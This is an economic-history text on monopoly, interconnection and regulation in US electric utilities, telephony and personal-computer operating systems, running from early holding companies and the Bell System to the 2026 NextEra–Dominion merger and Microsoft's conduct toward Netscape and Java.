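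The 16 largest groups are said to have controlled more than 75 percent of American generation in the late 1920s, and the 40 largest 89 percent of output in 1931. The eight largest are said to have controlled 73 percent of the investor-owned industry in 1932, a figure that excludes public power. Private utilities provided 94 percent of utility generation that year, so if this estimate refers to generation, the eight groups had about 69 percent of the total. The three estimates are then roughly compatible, although the years differ slightly.

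By 1916 most urban areas already had a single electric company, so a household's choice of supplier did not change when a holding company bought the local one. The holding companies concentrated decisions about finance, purchasing and expansion across many local monopolies.

### How much the technology decided

McGuire and Granovetter think accounts based on efficiency leave out much of what happened. They argue that a circle of executives who had worked together under Edison promoted one model of the industry, in which a private company sold only electricity, supplied it from large central stations, and kept expanding. This model competed with municipal utilities, firms that sold steam heat along with electricity, and railways that sold surplus current. Another executive, Henry Doherty, favored serving only the most profitable customers, and at a 1902 convention he physically wrestled one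 of Insull's allies for control of the chalkboard.

Besides offering lower prices, some private utilities bribed city officials or sold at a loss to drive out a competitor. Others persuaded General Electric not to supply cities, or bankers not to lend to them. Between 1905 and 1907, the National Civic Federation, a body of business, labor and civic leaders, ran a study of public and private ownership. McGuire and Granovetter conclude from the participants' papers that the federation's officers and utility executives deliberately steered the study toward private ownership under state regulation. Most historians agree that the study strongly influenced state laws.

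Experience abroad supports McGuire and Granovetter on ownership. It is hard to argue that the technology required private owners when public utilities became the norm in Scandinavia, Germany, the Netherlands and parts of Britain and Canada, where engineers had access to much the same generators and transformers. McGuire and Granovetter also report that nearly all scholarly studies of the pre-1905 American industry found that public utilities charged less than private ones for service at least as good.

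Their case is weaker on the disappearance of isolated plants. Their figures end in 1907, when turbines were still spreading, and the later fall in heat rates gave factory owners a good reason to stop making their own electricity regardless of the law. The decline of American municipal utilities, from about 8 percent of generation around 1900 to 5 percent in 1932, is harder to attribute to either cause, because private systems were growing larger and more efficient but also operated under rules their own executives had helped to write.

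The role of finance is consistent with both accounts. Equipment was expensive, so electric companies needed access to bankers, and personal connections affected who had that access. Hausman used a 1916 federal report to identify 131 Boston residents who together held posts or board seats at 217 electric companies in 26 states and at 117 financial institutions. All but four of the 79 electric companies in the Boston area shared a director or officer with another. These links show that information could travel easily, but they don't show that anyone used it to exclude a competitor. The federal report raised the concern that whoever controlled credit would control the entire industry, but it also acknowledged that monopoly within a territory could save money through load diversity.

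The technology explains why fewer, larger plants came to generate electricity and why each area tended to have one network. Politics and finance explain more about who owned the networks. Engineering explains least about why distant utilities were brought under one parent company, and Congress later came close to testing this.

### What the 1935 act broke up

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating the holding companies in 1928, and Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and get its approval to issue securities. Section 11 also required each company to keep to a single, geographically integrated system and to simplify its layers of ownership. Executives called this the "death sentence." The House of Representatives initially removed it, but Congress restored it after learning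 that holding companies were paying for their lobbying with money from the operating utilities, which could pass the expense on to customers.

Enforcement took almost two decades. The companies fought even the requirement to register until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1938. The SEC then invited them to propose their own breakups, but most argued in their proposals that they should keep what they had. The SEC started formal proceedings against the largest groups in 1940, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup requirement, known as the "death sentence", in 1946. By 1953 most systems had complied.

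The law greatly reduced holding companies' ownership of electric utilities. Pérez-González reports that 86 percent of electric utilities belonged to a holding company in 1935 and 40.8 percent in 1955. The share with more than two layers of owners above them fell from 64 percent to 2.3 percent.

Pérez-González also examined how the independent companies performed, using records from 291 utilities between 1937 and 1960. He based his comparison on geography, because parents might have sold their worst companies or their best, which would skew a simple comparison. The law forced groups with scattered holdings to sell more than compact groups, whatever the quality of their companies. A utility was three times as likely to become independent when 75 percent of its group's companies were more than 500 miles from the ultimate parent as when 25 percent were. He found that independent utilities were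 more productive, wasted less energy and made higher profits than those that stayed in groups. Where the parent had challenged the act in court, independence also led to lower prices for customers.

These results are preliminary, and they rely on the assumption that distance from the parent affected later performance only by making a breakup more likely. If distant utilities were also in faster-growing regions, that growth could explain some of the improvement. The results also do not show that holding companies were useless in 1910, when engineers and capital were harder to find. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that utilities needed a distant parent to operate efficiently in the 1940s and 1950s.

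The act dispersed control among companies but left the local monopolies in place. After 1953 a typical private utility still owned the plants, the long-distance lines and the wires to each house, and its customers still could not choose another supplier.

### Opening the plants and the lines

That arrangement lasted while larger plants kept making electricity cheaper, which they nearly stopped doing in the 1960s. The average size of a fuel-burning or nuclear plant more than doubled during the decade, but the fuel energy needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell only from about 10,800 to 10,500 Btu. Fuel prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and the cost of building nuclear plants rose from about $150 per kilowatt in 1971 to over $1,200 in the early 1980s. Utilities with expensive new plants no longer had an obvious advantage over smaller generators.

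Congress opened generation to competition first. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required utilities to buy power from certain small renewable plants and from factories that produced heat and electricity together, at the price the utility would otherwise have paid to make or buy it. But the local utility was still an independent generator's only practical customer. In 1992 Congress made it easier to build plants solely for the wholesale market and let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order utilities to carry other companies' power. In 1996 FERC required owners of the transmission lines it regulated to give others access on the same published terms they applied to themselves.

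Generation and transmission had always been physically separate, but competition came only after the economics of power plants changed and a series of laws about access to the wires passed. The wires remained monopolies. Some states later let households choose who sold them electricity, with disputed effects on prices.

Congress repealed the 1935 act in 2005, effective February 2006. Utilities in distant states could again belong to the same parent company if the remaining federal and state regulators agreed. Independent generators have been merging too. The U.S. Department of Justice required Constellation, the largest owner of American nuclear plants, to sell some power plants before it could complete its $26.6 billion purchase of Calpine, the country's largest producer of electricity from natural gas.

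### The NextEra–Dominion merger

In May 2026 NextEra Energy, which owns Florida's largest electric utility, agreed to acquire Virginia's Dominion Energy for about $67 billion in shares. S&P Global (2026) described the combined company as the world's largest regulated electric utility, with 110 gigawatts of generating capacity, and said the main reason for the deal was rising demand, particularly from data centers in Virginia. The combined company would have about 10 million customer accounts. Under the 1935 act, the two companies would have had to persuade the SEC that systems in Florida and Virginia belonged together.

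NextEra and Dominion's argument from scale differs from Insull's because it relies mostly on cheaper purchasing, construction, finance and operation, and hardly at all on connecting customers with different peaks. At the Virginia hearings in November, NextEra's chairman, John Ketchum, cited gas plants that cost 37 percent less, solar plants that cost 24 percent less and operating costs 70 percent below the national average, according to WVTF's *Dominion/NextEra Merger deal bonuses, risk to ratepayers weighed as SCC hearings continue* (2026). But the companies' witnesses could not say how much the merger itself would save, according to Heckt, in *Dominion-NextEra merger hearings wrap up at the SCC*. WTVR's *NextEra CEO lays out promises to Virginians in final Dominion merger testimony* reports that Ketchum also conceded that Dominion could meet the growth in demand alone, though he maintained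 that the two companies could do it more cheaply together.

Scott Hempling, an energy law professor who testified against the merger, raised objections that would have been familiar in 1935. He warned that NextEra's other businesses could raise the Virginia utility's borrowing costs or even bankrupt it, and that the parent could interfere in the utility's decisions or abuse transactions between affiliates. The companies accepted most of the safeguards state officials proposed, but rejected or altered some of those meant to protect the utility from the parent's financial troubles.

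Much of the public argument was about money for customers. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia regulators to hold hearing on proposed $67 billion Dominion-NextEra merger* reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger asked for a six-year freeze on base rates and credits of $29 a month for four years. The credits alone would total about $1,390 per household. The companies' final offer came to $540 for a typical household over the same period. The change in ownership would outlast either set of payments.

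In *Governor Lamont and Attorney General Tong Cite Concerns Over Rising Energy Costs* (2026), the State of Connecticut objected that the NextEra-Dominion merger would put all of New England's nuclear power under one company. A company that owns several plants in a wholesale market can sometimes gain by closing one, if the resulting price increase raises earnings at the others enough to offset the loss. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ closes NextEra-Dominion antitrust probe as state hearings continue* that the Justice Department closed its antitrust investigation in November, after the companies promised to let the regional grid operator's market monitor examine proposed plant retirements.

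Shareholders of NextEra and Dominion had approved the merger by September. On December 1, 2026, it still needed several regulatory approvals. S&P Global's *Understanding the NextEra-Dominion merger* (2026) described Virginia's as the most critical. The staff of Virginia's State Corporation Commission had recommended rejecting the original proposal, and its three commissioners had until January 11, 2027 to decide. The companies had asked FERC to approve the merger by the same date. They expected to complete it in the second half of 2027 (NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy, 2026).

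## Telephony: rival networks, one national system and its breakup

Unlike an electric lamp, which works equally well whichever company supplies the current, a telephone can reach only people on the same network or on one connected to it. Telephone companies therefore competed partly over whom their customers could call. From the mid-1890s to about 1920, many American towns had two telephone companies that refused to connect their networks. Historians disagree about whether this refusal allowed Bell to win or kept its rivals in business.

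Bell's early monopoly came from patents. According to *Telephomania* (2014), the Boston investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents agreed with Western Union in 1879 to divide the business, with Western Union keeping to the telegraph and the investors to the telephone. The second of the two fundamental patents expired in 1894. By then Bell had tried to reach little of the country, according to Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997). About 35 percent of American telephones were within 300 miles of Boston. Many small towns had a single public telephone, on a line shared with several other towns. Nobody could call in, and one conversation occupied the line for every town on it.

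### What the independents built

At least 1,074 commercial telephone companies independent of Bell began operating between 1894 and 1898, and this count omits those that failed before the 1902 census. They did best in the Midwest, where they put exchanges (offices that switch calls) in market towns and connected them with short lines. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, an independent that opened in 1896 with 400 subscribers had 2,300 by the end of 1897, about 1,000 more than Bell had.

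By 1907 the independents owned about half of the country's telephones, but some independents in places Bell did not serve had connected to Bell's lines. Mueller's figures imply that 2.3 million of the 6.2 million telephones, or 37 percent, were on networks that did not connect with Bell. Competition within towns peaked slightly earlier, in 1904, when 60 percent of places with more than 5,000 people had two unconnected exchanges.

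Bell's average annual charge for local service fell from more than $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910, according to *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998). The number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7 percent a year from 1894 to 1907, compared with 9.7 percent a year in the previous decade.

Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T, Bell's parent company, in 1907, denied that competition had caused the price cuts. He had some evidence, since Bell's business rate fell almost as much between 1894 and 1909 where it had no rival (47 percent) as where it had one (48 percent). Richard Gabel argued in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that Bell had made no comparable cuts while its patents protected it. After 1894, an independent company could also have entered almost any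 town, which gave Bell a reason to cut prices before one arrived. The figures don't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of falling costs, but the timing suggests that competition explains a large part of the decline.

### Why neither side wanted to connect

In 1907 J.W. Gleed, of Bell's Missouri and Kansas company, told the Missouri legislature that if an exchange with about 1,000 subscribers connected to a rival with 6,000, the smaller exchange's subscribers could reach seven times as many people at no expense to its owner. Gleed considered this unfair to the larger company, which had paid to build its network.

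Many independents agreed with him. In 1896, an independent in Norwalk, Ohio, went to court to demand a connection to Bell's exchange. The other Ohio independents persuaded it to drop the case because they were afraid it would win. They had lines to dozens of small towns that Bell did not serve, and a legal right to connect would have let Bell use those lines too. Courts were generally unsympathetic to such claims anyway, holding that a common carrier, a company obliged to serve the whole public, did not have to serve its competitors.

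Mueller calls this rivalry access competition. Each network tried to become more useful by reaching people the other did not, so both built lines to small towns and sold cheap party lines, which several households shared. In 1917, AT&T counted 19,550 places with a telephone exchange. Only about 30 percent of households had a telephone by 1920, but lines reached practically every settled area.

Two networks could survive in one city because most people called few others. In Buffalo in 1891, half of Bell's customers called fewer than 30 different numbers in a month, and 7.8 percent called 100 or more. Businesses with many customers often had to subscribe to both networks. The Hotel Oregon in Portland had the independent's telephones in its 400 rooms and Bell's in the lobby and hallways, so guests had to leave their rooms to call a Bell subscriber. In a student's 1916 survey in Los Angeles,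 all 50 businessmen and 66 percent of the 50 housewives said the divided service troubled them.

### Vail connects with some of them

Vail stopped trying to keep every independent off Bell's lines. Starting in October 1907, Bell let independents that did not compete directly with it connect without using Bell's telephones. Bell soon connected even with exchanges that kept their links to a rival long-distance company.

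Suppose a city has a Bell exchange and an independent exchange, each with 3,000 subscribers. Ten nearby towns, with 200 telephones each, connect only to the independent. Its customers can reach 5,000 telephones, while Bell's can reach only 3,000. If eight of the towns add a connection to Bell and keep their existing one, Bell's customers can reach 4,600. Bell has cut its disadvantage from 2,000 telephones to 400 without buying any exchanges or letting its city rival's customers call its own. The towns also benefit, so they have no reason to refuse.

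The share of independent telephones outside Bell's territory that connected with Bell rose from 25 percent at the start of 1907 to 81 percent by 1910. Each connection made Bell more useful to its own customers and reduced what competing independents could offer that Bell could not.

The United States Telephone Company of Ohio, one of the strongest independents, tried to use contracts to keep local companies from connecting with Bell. In 1908 it provided long-distance service to 800 exchanges, which had promised to use no other long-distance company for 99 years. That year, sixteen local companies in Ohio and Indiana broke their contracts and connected with Bell. The company sued under antitrust law, but the court decided that its own contracts were the monopoly and struck them down. Bell also cut its rates on selected Ohio routes. Its long-distance traffic there rose 53 percent and its revenue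 fell 12 percent, but the rate cuts hurt the smaller company much more. The smaller company's president arranged to sell it, and the bankers J.P. Morgan & Co. ended up with it.

### Long-distance patents and bankers

Bell's long-distance network mattered less to most subscribers than nearby connections did, though older histories often say the independents lost because they couldn't match it. Decherney and colleagues cite AT&T figures showing that 98 percent of calls from cities and 95 percent of those from small towns went no farther than 50 miles. At that distance Bell and the independents used the same equipment. Bell did have a technical advantage over longer distances, including the rights to the loading coil, which Michael Pupin of Columbia University invented to preserve speech quality over long wires. The independents could not offer calls over more than about 300 miles. A subscriber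 in Muncie, Indiana, could choose Bell and call New York, or choose the independent and call the towns ten and twenty miles away. For most people the second was more useful, which is why losing exclusive regional connections hurt the independents so much.

A lack of capital was a more serious weakness for the independents. In 1899, a group that included the financier Peter Widener planned to fund a national long-distance network for them, but Widener withdrew at J.P. Morgan's request and the plan collapsed. According to Gabel, bankers were also reluctant to lend to exchanges that had no outside connections. Bell needed capital too. Its return on investment had dropped from nearly 46 percent a year under the patents to about 8 percent in 1900–1906, and the cost of its rapid expansion allowed a banking group that included Morgan to take control in 1907 and install Vail.

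After the financial panic of 1907, the independents had increasing trouble raising money, and Bell began buying them. In 1910 Vail and a Morgan partner met about 25 independent leaders at a Chicago hotel and proposed dividing the country, with AT&T taking most of the large cities and long-distance lines and the independents taking the smaller places. Bell faced a competing exchange in 59 percent of its cities of 5,000 or more people at the beginning of 1907, but in only 37 percent by October 1913.

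### The Kingsbury Commitment and the 1921 law

Bell's purchases led to a federal antitrust suit and renewed calls for the government to take over the telephones. In December 1913, AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the Justice Department in a letter that AT&T would sell its controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. These promises are now called the Kingsbury Commitment.

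The third promise had strict conditions. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents per call on top of the normal charge. It could connect only with Bell exchanges more than 50 miles away, beyond the range of most calls. Its customers could call Bell's customers but not receive calls from them. Mueller found no sign that any sizable independent accepted these terms.

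The ban on purchases was much more effective until about 1917, when the Justice Department began to allow exchanges of territory. In Buffalo, in western New York, Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as its independent rival. The independent had installed automatic switches and advertised its lower rates, but subscribers kept moving to Bell's larger network. In Jamestown, where the independent was larger, they moved to it instead. The companies agreed that Bell would take Buffalo and the independent would take Rochester and Jamestown. Neither gained much in total size, and customers in all three cities lost their choice of network.

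The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed competing telephone companies to merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. About 1,000 places still had competing exchanges after the First World War. Many independent companies supported the law because they wanted to sell, and some warned Congress that they would otherwise go bankrupt. *Telephones* (King, 1922) estimated that AT&T controlled about four-fifths of the American telephone business.

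Hundreds of independents survived, but most no longer competed with Bell. Time later reported that 1,618 of them had about 18 percent of the country's telephones. Each typically had a territory to itself and sent its long-distance calls over Bell's lines.

### Would connection have saved the rivals?

Gabel argues that Bell's refusal to connect confined the independents to their own territories. He thinks that with full interconnection in the early years, the two sides would have ended up more evenly matched and customers would not have needed two telephones. He admits that Bell's money might have overwhelmed the independents anyway, and that many of them did not want to connect.

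Mueller draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The independents grew fastest when Bell excluded them, and their network began to fall apart when Bell offered connections. He argues that rivalry between separate networks spread the telephone across the country, and that connection on Bell's terms ended that rivalry. Gabel and Weiman also describe interconnection as a retreat from competition. They find that growth in telephones per person slowed to 5.1 percent a year after 1907, less than under the patent monopoly. But they note that competitors had by then filled most of the gaps Bell had left, so growth would probably have slowed anyway.

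A few places tested compulsory connection. Wisconsin ordered Bell to open its long-distance lines to the larger independent exchange in La Crosse, in return for a surcharge. Bell's local customers gradually left, and its exchange closed after four years. In Janesville, where the order also covered local calls, market shares stabilized, but the companies eventually merged. As Mueller's theory would predict, connection did not preserve local competition in either town. But the independent won in La Crosse, which suggests Gabel was right to think equal access could have changed who survived.

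The two historians are partly describing different kinds of connection. Bell refused to connect with companies that competed for its customers but offered connections to those that did not. It needed both policies because refusing everyone would have left the small towns to its rivals, while connecting with everyone would have given up its advantage in the cities.

Customers also had less choice about the outcome than the mergers suggest. In June 1915, Los Angeles voters supported compulsory connection of the city's two telephone systems by 63,194 to 14,921. Most voters wanted a way to call everyone, which did not necessarily require a single owner. A city engineer had already estimated that a switching center to join the systems would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of the companies' combined revenue. The city then required the companies to merge,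 and Bell owned the combined system.

### Opening the telephone set and the long-distance call

Bell's monopoly extended to the equipment in people's homes. Its published terms of service forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied, including the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service from 1934, sided with AT&T in 1955, but an appeals court overruled it the following year.

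In 1968 the FCC went further and ruled that customers could attach devices such as the Carterfone to the telephone network as long as the devices did not harm it. The Carterfone, sold by Thomas Carter, linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone so that people in the field could talk to callers. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective unit from it before they could plug in another company's equipment. In the second half of the 1970s, the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards and a common plug and jack. Any manufacturer whose product met the standards could then sell telephones, answering machines or modems directly to the public.

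The jack was a fixed interface between two layers, telephones and the network, but it allowed competition only in telephones. Customers could buy a telephone from dozens of firms, but they still had to connect it to the local company's wire.

Long-distance service opened to competition after microwave radio could carry calls between cities without a continuous cable. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company, later known as MCI, to offer private lines by microwave over AT&T's objections. When MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls, the commission tried to stop it and then declined to make AT&T provide the local connections MCI needed. Courts reversed both decisions, in 1977 and 1978.

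### Why the 1984 breakup stopped at the local loop

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and they settled in 1982. In January 1984, seven new regional companies took over AT&T's local networks, while AT&T kept long-distance service and equipment manufacturing. The settlement required the regional companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and initially barred them from selling most long-distance service.

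The breakup divided the system according to which parts seemed able to support competition. Several firms could make telephones or carry calls between cities, but it seemed wasteful to run a second local loop, the wire from the nearest exchange, to every house. In 1987 a federal court still described the local exchange as a natural monopoly.

Baxter's law grew out of this situation. Because its local prices were regulated, AT&T had good reason to give its long-distance rivals poor connections. It could also charge some of its long-distance costs to local customers, who had no alternative. Separating the businesses removed these motives. A regional company that could not sell long-distance service gained little by favoring one carrier over another, so regulators no longer had to detect every delayed repair or noisy line. The local monopolies remained, but they had less reason to use their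 position against firms in other layers.

### Leased lines after 1996

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to open local telephone service to competition too. The regional companies had to connect with rival networks, let customers keep their numbers when they switched providers, and lease parts of their networks at regulated prices. They could enter the long-distance business in their own territories once they had opened their local networks to competitors.

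An entrant could build its own switch and rent only the loops, or it could rent everything it needed, including the switch, and run little more than marketing and billing. The second method let AT&T and MCI offer local service to millions of households without building local networks, but their costs then depended on a regulated price that their main competitors wanted to raise. Critics of the rules argued that cheap leases discouraged everyone from building new networks, because an entrant could rent instead and an owner would have to share whatever it built.

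Many entrants went bankrupt when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001. In 2004 an appeals court threw out important parts of the leasing rules, and AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers. The FCC soon ended the requirement to lease switches for household service. Rivals could still rent copper loops in many places, but they had lost the cheapest way to enter the market.

Meanwhile, the regional companies had been merging. SBC, originally the regional company for Texas and neighboring states, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought its former parent, AT&T, and took the AT&T name, then added BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX in 1997 and with GTE, the largest independent, in 2000 to form Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006. These mergers left six of the original seven regional companies as part of AT&T or Verizon.

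Decherney and colleagues object to calling this a restoration of the Bell System. In 2011, the new AT&T could offer local telephone service in only about half the country, and about 29 million households received voice service over internet connections from cable companies and others. At the end of 2008, the United States had more than 277 million wireless subscriptions, over twice the number of traditional phone lines. The old Bell System had no such competition. But most of the new competition came from other kinds of network, with their own wire or radio links to customers, and much less came from firms that leased Bell's local lines.

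### Three wireless networks and a few local wires

Telephone and cable companies have both continued to consolidate. Verizon completed its purchase of Frontier in January 2026, regaining local networks in several states that it had sold to Frontier ten years earlier. AT&T agreed in 2025 to buy most of the household fiber business of Lumen, which had inherited the territory of US West, one of the seven regional companies created by AT&T's breakup. In most places, the main alternative to the telephone company's wire is still the local cable company's, and two of the largest cable companies, Charter and Cox, agreed in 2025 to merge.

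Three companies, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, operate the national wireless networks. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, the government tried to establish Dish as a fourth national carrier. In August 2025 Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and to rely on AT&T's network for most of its mobile service. That same month, T-Mobile bought the wireless business of UScellular, the largest regional carrier. Customers can choose from many other brands, including those of the cable companies Comcast and Charter, but most of them rent capacity from one of the three.

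## Personal-computer operating systems: an open machine with one software supplier

American regulators spent decades getting AT&T to accept other companies' equipment on its network. In 1981 IBM, which dominated business computing, voluntarily invited other companies to make parts and programs for its first personal computer. By the early 1990s IBM had lost control of the machine's design, mostly to two of its suppliers, Microsoft and Intel.

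### Why IBM bought the parts

IBM normally designed its computers itself and kept the details secret. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute its departure from this practice to a shortage of time. For most of the 1970s, the buyers of personal computers were hobbyists and gamers. Toward the end of the decade, IBM's corporate customers started buying them too, and another firm's design seemed likely to become the office standard. Designing a computer the usual way might have taken IBM two or three years, but the chief executive gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than one year and excused it from most company procedures.

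The IBM group bought its processor from Intel and got memory, disk drives and printers from other outside suppliers. It wanted the leading operating system, CP/M, but CP/M's owner was afraid of revealing his secrets to IBM, and the talks failed. IBM then went to Microsoft, a company of 32 people, which bought a CP/M clone from another firm so it would have something to supply.

The contract let Microsoft sell the same system to anyone else. IBM sold it as PC DOS, and Microsoft licensed it to other manufacturers as MS-DOS. It is less clear why IBM agreed to this, but it was in a hurry, no other company yet made a compatible machine, and IBM had kept one important part of the computer for itself.

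IBM's managers had officially forecast sales of about 200,000 machines, a figure they kept low on purpose, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

### Copying the start-up code

IBM kept control of the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored on a chip. It starts the computer and then carries out simple requests from other software, such as reading a key press or putting a letter on the screen. Many popular programs called the BIOS directly, so they could fail on an MS-DOS machine with a different BIOS.

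IBM printed the entire BIOS code in a manual for developers. Competitors could read it, but copyright law prevented them from copying it. In 1983, in a case Apple brought against the clone maker Franklin, an American appeals court confirmed that copyright covered programs stored on chips. But copyright protects the code itself, so other programmers may write different code that does the same job.

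Competitors used a "clean room" to write their own versions of IBM's BIOS. One group of engineers studied IBM's code and described how it responded to each request. A second group, whose members had never seen that code, wrote a new program from the description. If a few lines resembled IBM's, the competitor could show that its programmers had not copied them.

Compaq began selling a compatible computer made this way in 1983. The following year Phoenix Technologies started licensing its own clean-room BIOS to other manufacturers. A new company could now buy a processor from Intel, license MS-DOS from Microsoft and the BIOS from Phoenix, and sell a computer that ran the IBM PC's programs.

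In Baldwin's terms, the BIOS was no longer a strategic bottleneck.

### IBM tries to take back the machine

For a few years IBM, Intel and Microsoft shared technical leadership of the PC, each supplying something the others needed. IBM's position weakened in 1986, when Compaq beat it to market with the first PC built around Intel's new 386 processor. Intel strengthened its own position by keeping the 386 to itself. It had licensed its earlier processors to other chipmakers, partly because IBM wanted a second source. Intel's main competitor, AMD, did not sell a version of the 386 until 1991. Buyers could choose among dozens of computer makers, but all of them depended on Intel for the newest processor and on Microsoft for the operating system.

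In the late 1980s IBM tried to regain control with a new line of computers, the PS/2, and a proprietary expansion bus called Micro Channel. An expansion bus is the set of slots and connections that link add-on cards, such as a modem or a disk controller, to the rest of the computer. Cards made for earlier PCs did not fit Micro Channel. An office switching from 100 PCs with two $300 cards in each would have had to replace $60,000 worth of cards. IBM also stopped selling its most popular model, the PC/AT, in the United States.

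Customers could refuse IBM's Micro Channel bus because they could buy compatible machines elsewhere. In the summer of 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and several other manufacturers announced a competing bus, EISA, which accepted old cards as well as new ones. IBM's managers had valued Micro Channel partly because it would help PCs use data stored on mainframes, but few PC buyers needed that yet.

Bresnahan and colleagues attribute the mistake to a conflict inside IBM. The PC division had to move quickly and risk some failures, while the mainframe division depended on a reputation for reliability. When a cheap home model, the PCjr, sold badly in 1984, other divisions complained that it had damaged the IBM brand. IBM's salespeople also resented losing commissions to Sears, which sold the same computers. In early 1985 IBM ended the PC division's independence. New models then required wide consultation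 and came out later and at higher prices than competitors' machines.

This account explains IBM's poor decisions better than it explains Microsoft's rise. If IBM had moved faster, it might have stayed the leading computer maker, but it would still have competed against firms with the same chips and operating system. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM could not have entered the market in time without buying those parts from outsiders, so they do not accept the common view that doing so was foolish.

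IBM's other attempt was OS/2, an operating system it first developed with Microsoft. Microsoft was also selling Windows, which ran on top of MS-DOS and worked with the programs people already owned. After Windows 3.0 succeeded in 1990, the partnership broke up and IBM continued developing OS/2 alone.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999), issued by Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, describe how IBM's attempt to compete with Windows failed. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to persuade software companies to write for OS/2 Warp, a new version of its operating system, and to imitate part of Windows so that Windows programs would run on it. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 programs and 10 percent of the market. IBM stopped competing with Windows for general users in 1996. Even while it still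 had hopes for OS/2, it had calculated that its PC company would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales volume if it didn't install Windows 95.

### The applications barrier to entry

Jackson blamed the failure of OS/2 on the network effect between users and software companies, which he called the applications barrier to entry.

Suppose a company would have to spend $500,000 to adapt its drawing program to a second operating system. If one user in a hundred buys the program and each sale brings in $50 after other costs, the company needs a million users on the new system to break even. BeOS, a system that handled sound and video well, had about 750,000. The company would make 7,500 sales there and bring in $375,000, so it would stay with Windows. If several hundred software companies adapted their programs at once, BeOS might attract enough users for all of them to recover their costs, but each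 company does better by waiting for the others.

Small systems could survive despite the barrier. A company could sometimes do well by offering the first spreadsheet or word processor on a new system, because it had no competitors there. But that incentive disappeared once each of the main categories had a program, usually long before the system had enough programs to replace Windows. BeOS survived largely because people installed it alongside Windows.

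A copy of Windows would have avoided the problem, because existing programs would have run on it. Compaq had copied the BIOS, but the BIOS was small enough for one team to reproduce. Windows 98 offered developers nearly 10,000 functions, and Microsoft kept adding more. IBM had far more money than the early clone makers and still could not keep up with Windows.

According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95 percent in the last couple of years. Its share would still have been well above 80 percent if Apple's Macintosh were included. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. The Macintosh had over 12,000, but still could not attract enough users to limit what Microsoft charged.

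The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry* disputed Jackson's reliance on the 70,000 programs. The number overstates what a newcomer would need, since nobody uses more than a small fraction of them. But Jackson also argued that buyers wanted to be sure of finding programs for needs they didn't have yet, and of getting new versions of those they already used. A rival with the best 500 programs might satisfy most buyers at first and still seem risky. The failure of OS/2 is better evidence for the barrier than any count of programs, although it is only one case, and IBM had made other mistakes.

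### Charging for every computer

Before the applications barrier became an issue in court, the Justice Department objected to how Microsoft licensed MS-DOS. Many computer makers had a per-processor license, which required them to pay Microsoft for every computer they shipped with a given type of processor, whether or not it contained Microsoft's software. The department estimated that such licenses covered about 60 percent of MS-DOS sales to computer makers in Microsoft's 1993 fiscal year.

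Suppose MS-DOS costs $30 per computer and a compatible system costs $20. A manufacturer would ordinarily save $10 by choosing the compatible system. Under a per-processor license, it would owe Microsoft $30 anyway, so installing the cheaper system would bring its license fees to $50 per computer. Even if the rival gave its software away, the manufacturer would save nothing by switching.

DR DOS, a competitor at the time, ran most MS-DOS programs, so the applications barrier alone would not have protected Microsoft from it. Microsoft agreed to stop using per-processor licenses in a 1994 settlement. By then Windows was replacing MS-DOS as the system developers wrote for, and a clone of MS-DOS was no longer enough to compete with Microsoft.

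### Netscape and Java

The next serious threats to Microsoft were a web browser and a programming language. Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and people installed it on Windows like any other application. Developers could write programs that ran inside Navigator, which had versions for more than fifteen operating systems, so a program that depended only on the browser would run on all of them. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, had a similar purpose, and in 1995 Netscape agreed to distribute the software needed to run Java programs with every copy of Navigator.

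If developers wrote for the browser and Java, users could choose another operating system without losing their programs. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in a May 1995 memo that Netscape wanted to "commoditize the underlying operating system." The danger was still distant, because Navigator and Java together offered developers fewer than a thousand functions, about a tenth as many as Windows.

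Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. It barred computer makers from removing it and restricted how they could promote Navigator. It also made deals with internet providers, including AOL, that favored Internet Explorer, and distributed Java tools that led some developers to unknowingly write programs that worked only on Windows.

Farrell and Weiser's "potential competition" exception predicts this behavior. Microsoft was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to encourage developers to write for Windows while it obstructed two products that would have freed developers from depending on Windows. It may also have wanted to lead the browser market for its own sake, but it gave Internet Explorer away for free, so protecting Windows is a more likely motive.

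### The appeal and the remedy

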